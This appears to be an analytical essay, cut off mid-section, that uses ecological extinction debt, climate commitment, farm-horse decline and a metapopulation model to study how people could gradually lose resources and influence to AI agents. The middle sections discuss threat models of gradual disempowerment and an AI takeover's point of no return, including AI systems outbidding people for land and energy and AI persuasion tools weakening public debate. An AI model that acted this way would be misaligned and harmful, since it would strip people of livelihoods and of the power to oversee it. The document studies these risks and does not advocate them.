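# Extinction debt as a model for slow harm from AI competition for resources

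## What an extinction debt is, and why invading competitors may leave one

An extinction debt is the set of future extinctions that past changes have already made certain. Ecologists use the term when species survive for a time in places that can no longer sustain them, such as a forest reduced to scattered remnants, a pasture overgrown by trees, or a hillside full of foreign grasses. The species disappear years or centuries after the damage, and until then a species count may look normal.

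Extinction debt is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers argue that AI systems could gradually take over work, energy and land. If that happened, people might go on living well for some time after losing what supported that life. Applying the concept to people and AI is an inference from two separate literatures. The concept and field evidence come from ecology, and the account of the competitor comes from recent work on how people could lose influence to AI.

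In a stand of trees that live for three hundred years, slightly drier ground could kill every seedling in its first summer while hardly harming the deep-rooted adults. For decades the forest would look healthy, with as many species as before and nearly as many trees. But no young trees would replace the old ones, and when the last old tree died, the species would be gone from that place. Its local extinction would have become inevitable when the seedlings began to fail, perhaps two centuries earlier. A real case is under way in New Zealand, where several bird species that pollinated the shrub *Rhabdothamnus solandri* died out locally around 1870. The shrub needs these birds to set seed and has reproduced poorly ever since, but its populations are still there because it grows slowly and lives long.

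The name comes from *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May and colleagues, 1994), a letter in *Nature* that modelled competing species living in scattered patches of habitat. Each species dies out in some patches by chance and survives overall by colonizing others, so losing patches makes recolonization harder. In the model, even moderate destruction eventually wipes out the dominant competitor in the patches that remain, and further destruction removes the other species in order from the best competitor to the poorest. Because these extinctions come generations after the damage, the ecologists described them as a debt, "a future ecological cost of current habitat destruction".

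The strongest competitors die out first in this model because it assumes a trade-off in which species that are good at holding a patch are bad at reaching new ones. This trade-off is the most contested part of the theory. Ecologists have found little evidence for it in many ecosystems, and in many field studies the dominant competitors were the least likely to die out. The delay before extinction is better supported. A later version of the model produces it with only a partial trade-off, and so do models that treat all species as alike and leave their survival to chance. The letter's warning that a species may be common in the surviving fragments and still be headed for extinction also doesn't depend on the disputed order of loss.

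Jared Diamond had described the delay in 1972 as relaxation time, the time a system takes to settle at its new level after conditions change. Islands that lost habitat at the end of the last ice age, some 10,000 years ago, still appear to be losing species. The debt is the number of species still to be lost. It is largest just after the damage and falls with each extinction, reaching zero when the relaxation time is over. A place without a debt may therefore be in good health, or it may already have lost every species it was going to lose. Ecologists also measure the time to the first extinction, since a place can go for a while after the damage without losing any species.

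A debt exists only under three conditions. First, the population must have passed its extinction threshold, the level of habitat or resources below which it cannot sustain itself. In models of patchy habitat, a species stays above the threshold as long as the share of habitable patches exceeds the rate at which it dies out of patches divided by the rate at which it colonizes new ones. Second, the response must be slow, as it is in trees, or the species would disappear at once and leave no debt. Third, the loss must need no further harm. If logging stopped, an ordinary decline driven by logging would stop too, but a species with too little forest left would keep dwindling. Species just below their threshold take especially long to disappear, so they can look much like species just above it.

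### How ecologists detect a debt

The most direct evidence comes from experiments small enough for researchers to follow until the extinctions have happened. Researchers destroyed part of the moss in microcosms, tiny communities of insects living on moss, and found that the remaining species took 6 to 12 months to die out. They knew what the damage was and when it happened, which is rarely true in the field, but the results don't show how long larger organisms would survive. Researchers have also directly observed some delayed losses among larger animals. In the Amazon, bird species continued to disappear locally for 12 years after logging broke continuous forest into fragments.

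Most extinction debts unfold too slowly for anyone to observe, so ecologists infer them from comparisons. One method uses old maps to check whether today's species fit the past landscape better than the current one. A better fit points to a debt but doesn't show how large it is. Where old species counts also exist, researchers can estimate its size. They work out how many species a given amount of habitat used to hold, use that relationship to predict how many the remaining habitat can support, and subtract the prediction from the number there now. The method's weakness is that it assumes species and habitat were in balance in the past, which is often impossible to check.

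The other method compares an intact habitat with one that has been cut up. Researchers derive the rule from the intact habitat, use it to predict how many species the cut-up habitat should hold, and count any excess as debt. They must assume that the intact habitat is in balance and that the two habitats would hold similar numbers of species if neither had been disturbed.

Helm (2007), in *Formation and persistence of dry grassland diversity*, used both ideas to study Estonian alvars, thin-soiled grasslands on limestone that people kept open for centuries by grazing and mowing. When the grazing stops, shrubs and trees close in. She counted the characteristic plant species within a circle of 30-metre radius in each of 35 patches on the islands of Saaremaa and Muhu. From maps of the 1930s and of 2000, she measured each patch's area and its connectivity, which is the total area of the other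 patches, with distant ones given less weight. Between those dates, the islands' alvars shrank from 260 to 78 square kilometres. The landscape of the 1930s explained 27% of the variation in the number of species living there now, while the current landscape explained none.

To estimate the debt, Helm used the 14 patches that had kept at least a fifth of their old area (41% on average) as a reference for the other 21, which had kept only 6% on average. She derived a rule from the reference patches for predicting the number of species from area, applied it to the other 21 at their present size, and counted the species in excess of the prediction. For example, if a patch holds 30 species and the rule predicts 17, the excess of 13 is a debt of 43%. The average debt she found was also 43%, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 17 to 70%.

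That figure depends on assumptions about the 14 reference patches. Helm matched their species to the landscape of the 1930s because they had probably not lost many species yet. When she matched the same species to the present landscape, which assumes that the patches have already adjusted, the debt was only 11%. She thinks the higher number is more realistic, and the old landscape does explain more of the variation among the reference patches (44%, against 26% for the current one). Still, the estimate relies heavily on just 14 sites, which had themselves lost more than half their area. It seems well supported that these islands have a debt, but its size is much less certain. *Changes in plant species richness and population performance*, a later thesis, gives some evidence that such losses do occur. It reports that alvars in northern Estonia have lost almost 30% of their former specialist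 species.

By contrast, ecologists found no evidence of an extinction debt in similar Belgian grasslands that had suffered similar damage. The difference may come from the scale at which they measured or from how specialized the grassland species are. The negative finding is also hard to interpret, because the Belgian species might never have crossed their thresholds, or the vulnerable ones might have disappeared before anyone looked.

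Lifespan accounts for part of the variation between cases. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* covered 147 grassland remnants across Europe. Past landscapes predicted the number of long-lived specialist plant species better than current ones did, while short-lived specialist butterflies showed no sign of a debt over about 40 years. On Saaremaa and Muhu, however, the distribution of butterflies does follow past habitat better than present habitat. The delay is longer still for forest plants. In *Extinction Debt of Forest Plants Persists for More than a Century*, Vellend, Verheyen and colleagues (2006) identify "slow" species, those that seldom die out of a patch and seldom colonize a new one, as the most likely to carry a debt for a very long time. In Flemish Brabant, where people cleared much of the forest between 1775 and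 1900, such plants remain more common than models of a settled forest would predict.

The largest published estimates of extinction debt come from models, not counts. Wearn and colleagues estimated in 2012 that 80 to 90% of the extinctions due to past deforestation in the Amazon were still to come, and that about six species would disappear locally from every 2,500 square kilometres by 2050. They used the species–area relationship, the pattern that larger areas hold more species. In 2011, He and Hubbell argued that methods of this kind can overstate extinction rates, but in 2013 Halley and colleagues warned that they can understate losses. Across the wider literature, estimates of debt range from 9 to 90% of the species now living in a place, but only eight studies of natural systems between 2009 and 2017 gave such a figure. The debts that ecologists have dated are between 5 and 570 years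 old.

### Invading competitors and the missing extinctions

In all these cases people removed the habitat. A competitor can have a similar effect by occupying it. A meadow full of foreign grasses is no longer habitat for a native plant that cannot grow among them. Even so, invading plants have not caused many extinctions, whereas introduced predators such as rats and cats have quickly wiped out native animals in many parts of the world. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, found no native plant whose extinction they could attribute entirely to invading plants, although people have carried thousands of plant species to new places.

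Some of the contrast may come from how predation and competition affect a population. A predator kills adults, while a competing plant mostly takes the light, water and ground that the next generation would have used, so the adults already in place may live out their lives. That makes competition slower, but leaves open whether it eventually drives the population extinct.

On one view, invading competitors rarely drive native species extinct. The invader takes the best ground, and the natives survive in refugia, patches of marginal habitat that do not suit the newcomer. The trade-off that Tilman and colleagues used in 1994 supports this view, because it lets weak competitors survive beside strong ones if they are better at reaching empty patches. But it protects natives only if the invader is worse at reaching those patches. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome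 life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, worked out how an introduced species without that weakness could displace natives completely. They add that modern invaders differ from earlier ones because people bring them in repeatedly and in large quantities.

Sceptics about the threat from invading plants judge it by the extinctions recorded so far. Downey and Richardson quote one who saw no sign that foreign species, and plants in particular, are "significant causes of extinction", apart from predators in some lakes and island-like places. The review *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* judged the general claim "too unspecific to be either accurate or useful". Field surveys often support the sceptics, since the arrival of foreign plants tends to raise the number of species in an area. Downey and Richardson reply that a single such count cannot reveal an extinction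 in progress, and that a rising total can conceal the decline of particular native species.

The other answer is that the extinctions are still to come. Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, tested this idea in a Californian landscape where European grasses have confined native plants to patches of less favourable ground. They combined field measurements with a model of how species persist across patches, and found two ways the grasses had made the native plants less likely to survive. The patches had become smaller, so each produced less seed and was more likely to lose its population. The ground between them had also become harder for seeds to cross, so fewer reached empty patches. Even where the model predicted certain extinction, it could take hundreds of years.

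Gilbert and Levine (2010) quantified the mechanism in *Transforming Landscapes*, an earlier conference abstract on the same kind of plant community. Before the invasion, native plants also grew between the good patches, in populations that could not have sustained themselves but passed seed along. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the decline of these populations cut the rate at which some species colonized new patches by up to 90%. The harm was greater because the best habitat, which yields up to three times as much seed as the poorest, is also the most heavily invaded. A survey that recorded only whether each species was still present would miss nearly all of this.

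The number of extinctions so far cannot show whether native plants are safe or in extinction debt, because we would expect it to be low either way. If native plants colonize patches in their refugia as fast as they die out of them, competition has stalled and the species are safe. If they colonize more slowly, the species are in debt however many individuals remain. Almost any record so far is compatible with extinctions that are several centuries away, so anyone who claims a debt needs evidence beyond the claim that it is too early to tell. Gilbert and Levine provide some by estimating the rates of colonization and loss. But the extinctions themselves are still a forecast from a model of one community, and nobody has watched a case run to its end.

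Some of that evidence comes from partial losses. Downey and Richardson divide the path to extinction into six thresholds, from deaths exceeding births and immigration, through the loss of whole populations, to the death of the last individual and the last seed. They find abundant evidence of native plants crossing the earlier thresholds under pressure from invaders. At a site in New Zealand invaded by the foreign vine *Clematis vitalba*, 24% of native plant species could no longer be found after 26 years. The share was 37% among herbaceous plants and zero among tall trees. The trees may well have an extinction debt that has not yet shown because they live so long, although they may also simply cope better with the vine.

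Extinction is also hard to confirm in plants, because a species with no living plants may survive as seeds in the soil, some of which may last more than 400 years. Control of invasive plants may also have prevented some extinctions. Richardson nevertheless gives time as the main reason for the lack of clear cases, telling The Revelator, an environmental news site, that "invasions have not been around long enough". The evidence supports him that species are declining, but it doesn't firmly support either side on how many of them will eventually vanish.

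### AI agents and gradual disempowerment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act on the world, for example by buying, hiring or running software. Much of the concern about catastrophe from AI has centred on sudden events, such as an attack by people using AI or a seizure of control by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. This route requires no conspiracy among AI systems and no leap in their abilities.

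Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because these institutions cannot function without human work and thought. A shop sells coffee to ordinary customers because they have money, and most of them have it because someone needs their labour. In the United States consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work instead, wages would shrink and so would that influence. A government that drew its taxes mainly from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another, since companies that gain from automation could spend part of the gain on shaping policy and opinion. Firms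 that kept people in charge would lose ground to firms that did not.

This is an argument about incentives, and it has no evidence comparable to the Estonian maps. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the influence people have because they are needed is hard to recognize, since nobody has ever seen it absent. Much of the argument depends on the premise that AI can replace people in most kinds of thinking. One objection is that earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could compete for the complex ones as well.

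Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through owning capital or receiving public payments, while their share of economic influence falls towards nothing. Growth would continue, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that apparent prosperity could mask the shift in power. Gilbert and Levine similarly write that native plants' short-term survival can mask a course towards extinction. The parallel is suggestive, but grasses and economies are very different, and the resemblance does not show that losing influence leads to losing a livelihood. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, even in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. Competition for scarce resources could cause this. If AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, many people might be unable to afford necessities.

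## What it would mean for a human loss to be already committed

Ecologists measure extinction debt as the number of species a place holds now minus the number it can keep. Humans are one species, so a human debt measured this way could only be zero or one, and it would stay at zero as long as any people could still sustain themselves, even if half of humanity fell into poverty. A human debt therefore needs a quantity that can fall by degrees. The rest of the ecological idea still applies. The quantity has a level today and a lower level where it would settle under present conditions, and the gap between them closes over time.

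A committed loss is one that will follow from present conditions, even if those conditions get no worse, unless someone intervenes. The realized loss is the part that has already happened and people can observe.

### What to measure instead of species

A human loss could be measured by population, living standards or control over resources, and these measures can give different answers about the same event. Suppose a household spends $30,000 a year, all of it from wages, and has $200,000 in savings. AI then takes over its work, leaving it with $20,000 a year in public payments. Ignoring interest, the household can keep spending $30,000 a year for twenty years by drawing $10,000 a year from its savings. After that it must live on $20,000 a year.

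The household's income, its yearly claim on what the economy produces, fell by a third on the day the wages stopped and will fall no further. Its living standards have not fallen yet, but a loss of a third is already committed. The population may never fall, if people can live and raise children on $20,000.

Population is the closest match to what ecologists count, but it is a poor measure of harm. People can be miserable without dying out, and birth rates have fallen in many rich countries for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Control over resources is an attractive measure because it changes early, but it cannot be both the cause and the loss. If AI systems hold 40% of some resource, people hold the other 60%. If AI's share stops changing, people's share does too, so no loss of control is still to come, whatever happens to people afterwards. On this reading, relative disempowerment is a loss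 that occurs immediately, whereas absolute disempowerment can be committed before it occurs.

Political influence could keep falling after economic shares had stopped changing, because a government might take years to stop listening to citizens whose taxes it no longer needed. Living standards are still the best single measure of a debt, provided they are those of the people who stand to lose, since total output could rise while theirs fell.

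### Commitment in climate science

Warming also lags behind its cause, so climate scientists have had to define commitment carefully. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "climate change commitment" for the unavoidable future change that results from inertia in physical and social systems. It distinguishes several versions by what is held fixed. Applying these definitions to AI is an inference, since they concern only the climate.

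The constant composition commitment is the climate change still to come if the composition of the atmosphere stayed as it is today. The climate would keep changing because oceans, ice and land respond slowly. The AI counterpart is whatever decline people would still undergo, as they spent their savings or their old contracts ended, if AI's share of energy, land, compute and paid work stayed at today's level.

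The zero emissions commitment is the warming that would follow if people stopped emitting altogether. It is smaller than the constant composition commitment, because oceans and plants would keep taking up carbon dioxide and concentrations would fall. The counterpart of stopping emissions is that AI systems acquire nothing more. Their share could then shrink as equipment wore out and leases ended, and people might regain some resources without special effort. The parallel is imperfect because carbon dioxide does not replenish itself, whereas a firm run by AI agents could replace worn-out equipment from its earnings. Anyone applying the measure would have to decide whether such replacements count as new acquisitions.

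Researchers also use "committed emissions" for what existing infrastructure will go on to emit, a sense the IPCC's glossary does not define. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the world's fossil-fuel infrastructure of 2018 would emit about 658 gigatonnes more carbon dioxide, assuming that power plants last about 40 years, according to Inside Climate News' *How Much Global Warming Is Fossil Fuel Infrastructure Locking In?*. Coal plants were on average 11 years old in China and 12 in India, so most of their emissions lay ahead.

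The size of a committed loss also depends on what researchers count as already in place. Trout, Muttitt and colleagues, in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, looked at the supply side, counting oil and gas fields and coal mines that exist or are under construction. The AI counterpart is the energy, land and work that existing data centres, AI systems and contracts will take up over their expected lives. A chip that its owner replaces after a few years commits much less than a power plant built to supply it.

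Infrastructure commitments differ from the other two because they measure a future cause (emissions), and its effect (warming) has to be calculated separately. They also show that "committed" need not mean "unavoidable", since owners can close plants early. To keep warming to 1.5 °C, plants would have to close after about 25 years, some 15 years ahead of schedule, according to *‘Committed’ CO2 emissions jeopardize international climate goals, UCI-led study finds* (Bell, 2019), a university news release on Tong and colleagues' work.

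The IPCC also defines a constant emissions commitment, the climate change that would follow if people kept emitting at a constant rate. The counterpart for AI would be a share of resources that kept growing at today's pace. This version assumes the damage continues, so it does not describe a debt.

### The constant-share test

Of these versions, constant composition comes nearest to an extinction debt, because an extinction debt is a loss that needs no further harm. Let *s* be AI's present share of the resources people depend on, and *H* people's present living standard. Let *E*(*s*) be the level at which living standards would eventually settle if AI's share stayed at *s* for good. The committed loss is then

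*H* − *E*(*s*).

If *E*(*s*) is at least *H*, people have no committed loss, however much they have already lost. The constant-share test is therefore whether people's condition would still decline if AI's share of resources stayed at its present level. In the household example, *H* is $30,000 and *E*(*s*) is $20,000, so the committed loss is $10,000 a year until the savings run out. After that, the committed loss is zero and the whole loss is realized.

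The amount of a resource that AI systems use can change even if their share of it stays constant. If electricity supply doubled and AI's share stayed the same, AI systems and people would each use twice as much. The total amount of land hardly changes, so a constant share of it is nearly a constant amount, and the test is strictest there.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe *E*(*s*). Helm could estimate how many species the most damaged Estonian grasslands would keep by studying patches that had lost less. But no society has lived for decades with AI systems holding a large share of its resources, so there is no comparable case to study, and the figure for people has to come from a model.

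### Predictions, points of no return and lock-in

A loss can be predictable without being committed. Suppose AI's share of farmland were rising by one percentage point a year, and people would start to go hungry when it reached 70%. With the share at 40%, a forecaster could predict hunger in thirty years. But holding the share at 40% would prevent that hunger, so the loss would not yet be committed.

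The point of no return is a separate idea, and refers to the day people lose the ability to reduce a risk significantly. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people planning around an AI takeover should care about this day, which might come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, weak AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, but they are so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In another, AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that governments cannot take the risk seriously. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives the delayed effects of climate change as a reason to concentrate on the time when people can still act.

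A loss is committed if it will happen when people do nothing, whereas a point of no return has passed when people can no longer change the outcome. Either can occur without the other. In Kokotajlo's economic example, AI's present share might harm nobody, so there would be no committed loss under the constant-share test, even though nobody could stop the share from growing. By contrast, the household's loss is committed from the day the wages stop, but for twenty years a new job or a larger public payment would prevent it.

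One commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected to treating the point of no return as an event with a date. The moment when a falling ball becomes impossible to stop depends on how strong a net you have, and a point of no return likewise exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The commenter expected influence over something as complicated as AI to decline continuously, with no single decisive moment, and thought that anyone pessimistic about AI should conclude that most of the loss has already happened. Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point relative to a particular group and its current influence, so it arrives when the group has lost most of that influence. His post had also allowed that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago.

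The commenter seems right that any single date is an approximation, and part of the objection applies to committed losses too. The strength of the safety net does not affect a committed loss, which assumes that nobody intervenes. But a committed loss has a starting date only if there is a threshold, as there is for a population of trees, which either replaces itself or does not. If people's living standards would instead settle slightly lower with each extra point of AI's share, the committed loss would grow smoothly, and it would make more sense to ask how large it is than when it began.

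A committed loss differs from a permanent lock-in, which is a state that nobody can ever undo. A committed loss can be temporary, as when a family falls into poverty and its children later escape it. A lock-in need not involve any further loss of living standards, since people could live comfortably forever on payments from systems they could not influence. Trout and colleagues use "carbon lock-in" more loosely, to mean something that countries will have to overcome.

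### Horses on American farms

The horse is a useful hard case because its numbers peaked just as its replacement, the tractor, arrived. *Horses and Mules*, a table from the US Department of Agriculture, gives census counts that can be compared with the number of tractors. *The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927), a circular for Missouri farmers, gives the tractor figures for 1920 and 1925, and Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news outlet, gives the 1954 census figure.

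| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractors on farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 | almost none |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 0.25 |
| 1925 | 22.1 | 0.51 |
| 1954 | 4.1 | 4.69 |

By 1959 only 2.9 million horses and mules remained on farms.

The purchasing power of a horse, its price compared with other goods, peaked in 1911, but in Frame's annual figures the number of horses and mules on farms rose until 1919. Frame explained that farmers take a year or two to notice a glut and that a horse needs about four years to reach working age, so animals already born kept adding to the total. The First World War also supported prices. In cities and other places off farms, the number of horses was already falling, from 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920, according to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925).

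The constant-share test for 1920 holds the number of tractors at 246,000. On 100 Illinois farms surveyed around 1918, each tractor had displaced about two and a half horses. At that rate, all the tractors in the country had displaced some 600,000 animals, little more than 2% of the total. The rate is rough, since it comes from one prosperous farming region and leaves out trucks and cars. Even so, most of the later fall of 22 million required millions more machines, and better ones. Early tractors could not cultivate growing corn, and *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) largely attributes the long period in which farms used both horses and tractors to such technical limits.

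The collapse was therefore not committed at the peak, and it was not easy to predict. In 1927, with 800,000 tractors at work, Frame did not believe the horseless farm was near. Time magazine reported in the 1920s that the Department of Agriculture had advised farmers to breed more mares.

In January 1920, 2.5 million of the 19.8 million horses on farms were under two years old. At that rate of breeding, replacing the whole stock would have taken about 16 years. Frame put the upper limit for a horse's average life at about 17 years, so farmers were roughly replacing their horses or falling slightly short. By the 1925 census, the replacement time had risen to 27.7 years, far longer than a horse's average life. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the mid-1920s, reported that 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11% were under four.

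By the mid-1920s, part of the decline was already committed. Even if no farmer had bought another tractor, old horses would still have died faster than foals replaced them. Frame noted that even an immediate return to breeding would not have raised the number of working animals for three or four years. The size of the committed loss depends on whether we also assume that breeding would have stayed at the same rate. Farmers bred few foals because horses were cheap, so as horses grew scarce, prices would have risen and breeding would have recovered. Frame expected numbers to settle at a lower "level of normality". The committed loss was the difference between the number of horses at the time and that level, and nobody knew what the level would be.

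A good tractor gave farmers every reason to buy one, but its existence alone did not commit the whole fall in animal numbers. Counting the fall as committed from that point means holding the incentives fixed and letting the machines multiply, as the constant emissions commitment lets emissions continue. By that standard, almost anything predictable would count as committed. The constant-share test has a limit, though. In 1920 it would have found little committed loss, yet by 1959 nearly nine in ten of the animals were gone. Finding no committed loss means that stopping now would be enough, so large losses can still follow if nobody stops.

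### A growing population with a committed fall

Human populations can be in the reverse position, still growing when a later fall is already committed. The cause is population momentum, the growth or decline that follows from a population's age structure. In *The impact of population momentum on future population growth*, the United Nations (2017) projected the world's population assuming constant death rates, no migration, and an immediate move to replacement fertility, at which each generation exactly replaces itself. The projected total still rose from 7.4 billion in 2015 to 8.9 billion in 2050, because so many people were young and had yet to have children.

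A young population can also keep growing for a time after fertility falls below replacement. Suppose a population has 100 children, 70 people of parental age and 40 old people, 210 in all, and from now on every 100 parents have only 80 children, or about 1.7 births per woman where few children die. A generation later the 100 children are parents, the 70 parents are old, and there are 80 new children, so the total is 250. The next three totals are 244, 195 and 156, and the population keeps falling by a fifth each generation after that.

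With fertility constant and no other condition worsening, the population grows by almost 20% before it begins to fall two generations after the start. If fertility never changed, the population would eventually reach zero, but this is not a forecast, because fertility rarely stays the same for that long. If the same 210 people had enough children to replace themselves, the total would rise to 270 and then to 300, and stay there. The starting age structure is the same in both cases, so whether a fall is committed depends entirely on which level of fertility is held fixed. A claim that a loss is committed is therefore incomplete without a statement of what stays constant.

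Population momentum can also delay the effect of a remedy. In Japan, where fertility has been low for decades, the United Nations expects the population to shrink for several more decades even if fertility returned immediately and permanently to 2.1 births per woman. There are too few young adults for births at that rate to offset deaths in the large older generation.

None of these figures involves AI. A population like Japan's would fail the constant-share test because it would keep shrinking even if AI's share stayed constant, but AI would not have caused the decline. Anyone who applies the test to people therefore has to make two projections, one with AI's present share and one with an earlier, lower share, and attribute only the difference to AI.

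## A worked model of delay, threshold and deadline

The constant-share test depends on where living standards would settle if AI's share of resources stopped changing, and nobody can observe that level. Ecologists have the same problem with species that have just lost habitat, and one way around it is to use a model simple enough to solve. If a model of a single species scattered over many sites assumes that the occupied sites depend on one another, it has a sharp threshold, a long delay and a date after which returning the habitat no longer helps.

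### One species in many sites

The mathematical ecologist Richard Levins devised the basic model, and Tilman and colleagues extended it to several species and destroyed habitat in 1994. For one species the equation is

d*p*/d*t* = *cp*(1 − *D* − *p*) − *mp*.

Here *p* is the share of all sites that the species occupies, and d*p*/d*t* is how fast that share changes. *D* is the share of sites destroyed, so 1 − *D* − *p* is the share that is usable but empty. The colonization rate *c* measures how quickly the species spreads from occupied sites to empty ones, and *m* measures how often it dies out in a site it occupies. The model treats each site as either occupied or empty and leaves out births and deaths within it.

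The population settles where colonization and local extinction balance, at *p* = 1 − *D* − *m*/*c*. With *c* = 0.25 and *m* = 0.1, *m*/*c* is 0.4, so the species occupies 60% of sites when its habitat is intact. If a quarter of the sites disappear, it settles at 35%, and it comes within one percentage point of that level after about 31 units of time. It dies out only if at least 60% of the sites disappear.

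A quarter of the habitat can therefore be lost without leaving an extinction debt. That loss still commits the share of occupied sites to fall from 60% to 35%, but the fall is fairly quick and proportionate. Each percentage point of habitat lost reduces the share of occupied sites by one percentage point.

Real colonization and extinction rates vary from year to year. Amster, Robledo and Sepúlveda (2024), in *Persistence/extinction scenarios in an almost periodic metapopulation with competition and habitat destruction*, let *c* and *m* rise and fall in irregular cycles. They found that a species persists if colonization is stronger on average and dies out if extinction is stronger. When the two are nearly equal, the outcome is less clear, and a population may repeatedly fall close to zero without disappearing for good.

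### Adding mutual dependence

Many organisms do worse when they are rare. A plant with few neighbours receives little pollen, and a small flock may fail to drive off predators. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and the Allee threshold is the population size below which a group shrinks even where there is room for it. To put the effect into the model, ecologists replace *c* with *cp*/(*a* + *p*):

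d*p*/d*t* = [*cp*/(*a* + *p*)] · *p*(1 − *D* − *p*) − *mp*.

The new symbol, *a*, sets how strongly the sites depend on one another. When *p* equals *a*, colonization runs at half its full rate. With *a* = 0.1, a species that holds half the sites colonizes at five-sixths of the full rate, and one that holds 2% colonizes at one-sixth.

To find the levels at which the population holds steady, set the change to zero. Dividing by *p* and rearranging gives

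*p*² − (1 − *D* − *m*/*c*)*p* + *ma*/*c* = 0.

This equation has two solutions if 1 − *D* − *m*/*c* is greater than 2√(*ma*/*c*), and none if it is smaller. The loss at which the solutions disappear is the critical loss:

*D*\* = 1 − *m*/*c* − 2√(*ma*/*c*).

With *c* = 0.25, *m* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.1, the critical loss is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.2. While the habitat is intact, the two solutions are about 0.52 and 0.08. A population that starts above 0.08 settles at 0.52, and one that starts below 0.08 dies out. Once more than 20% of the habitat is gone, the population cannot hold steady at any level above zero, and it declines to zero from any starting point.

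So a 25% loss leaves an independent species at a stable 35% but is fatal to a species with *a* = 0.1. The critical loss falls with the square root of *a*, so even weak dependence lowers it considerably. At *a* = 0.01 it is 47%, compared with 60% without dependence. Above *a* = 0.225 the species cannot persist even in untouched habitat.

In *Allee effects and extinction debt*, Labrum (2011) looked for limits of this kind in another extinction-debt model and concluded that restoring habitat may be futile if Allee effects are strong enough. These limits differed from those of an earlier study by up to four orders of magnitude, although both studies used the same parameter values, so this part of the theory is not settled.

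Dependence between species can have a similar result. In *Habitat destruction and extinction in competitive and mutualistic metacommunities*, Klausmeier (2001) found that two species that help each other can both die out abruptly as habitat destruction increases.

### The restoration deadline

Suppose that a quarter of the habitat disappears at time 0, when the population is at 0.52, and that people later restore most of it, leaving 10% still missing. With 10% missing, the population again has two steady levels, 0.40 and 0.10. If the population is still above 0.10 when the habitat returns, it recovers towards 0.40. If it is below 0.10, it dies out even though the habitat could support it. The restoration deadline is the moment when the falling population reaches 0.10.

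To calculate the deadline, divide the fall from 0.52 to 0.10 into thin slices and add up the time the population spends in each. The time in a slice is its width divided by the speed of decline, so the deadline is

*T* = ∫ (*a* + *p*) / [*mp*(*a* + *p*) − *cp*²(1 − *D* − *p*)] d*p*,

with the integral running from 0.10 to 0.52 and *D* equal to 0.25. The answer is 122 units of time. Solving the equation for the whole path gives these shares of occupied sites:

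| Time | No restoration | Restored at 100 | Restored at 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 140 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 200 | below 0.01 | 0.39 | below 0.01 |

The population loses about half its sites in the first 35 time units, then takes another 87 to fall from 25% occupancy to 10%. At its slowest, when it occupies about a sixth of the sites, it declines nearly twenty times more slowly than at the start. A surveyor would find 20% of sites occupied at time 60 and 17% at time 80, and could easily mistake this drop for ordinary variation in a population that had declined and then stabilized.

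Restoration at time 100 succeeds, although the population takes about 40 more units to return to 0.25. Restoration at 120 barely succeeds, and the same recovery takes about 100 units. Restoration at 140 fails. The population is already down to 0.06, and the returned habitat only delays its fall to 1% of sites from about time 172 to about time 180.

Restoring more habitat delays the deadline only slightly. Restoring all of it would lower the threshold from 0.10 to 0.08 and move the deadline from 122 to 134. The calculation assumes that the habitat returns all at once. If restoration took 30 time units, people would have to begin well before the deadline.

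### Why a smaller excess gives a longer deadline

The deadline depends heavily on how far the loss exceeds the critical 20%. These figures keep the same starting population and the same restoration to 10% missing:

| Habitat lost | Deadline (units of time) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29 |
| 30% | 72 |
| 25% | 122 |
| 21% | 349 |
| 20.1% | about 1,260 |

If exactly 20% of the habitat were lost, colonization and local extinction would balance at a population of 0.20. A population falling from 0.52 would approach that level ever more slowly and never reach 0.10. With slightly more than 20% lost, colonization falls just short of local extinction at 0.20, so the population slowly declines past it. The closer the loss is to 20%, the smaller the shortfall and the slower the decline. Near this critical loss, the time the decline takes grows roughly in proportion to 1/√(*D* − *D*\*), so cutting the excess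 loss to a quarter about doubles the time. As the excess approaches zero, the deadline grows without limit.

Small excesses are the hardest to notice, but they leave the most time to act. The dangerous losses, such as the 25% loss, are large enough to set an early deadline but small enough that the decline before it is long and hard to notice.

### Habitat loss that keeps growing

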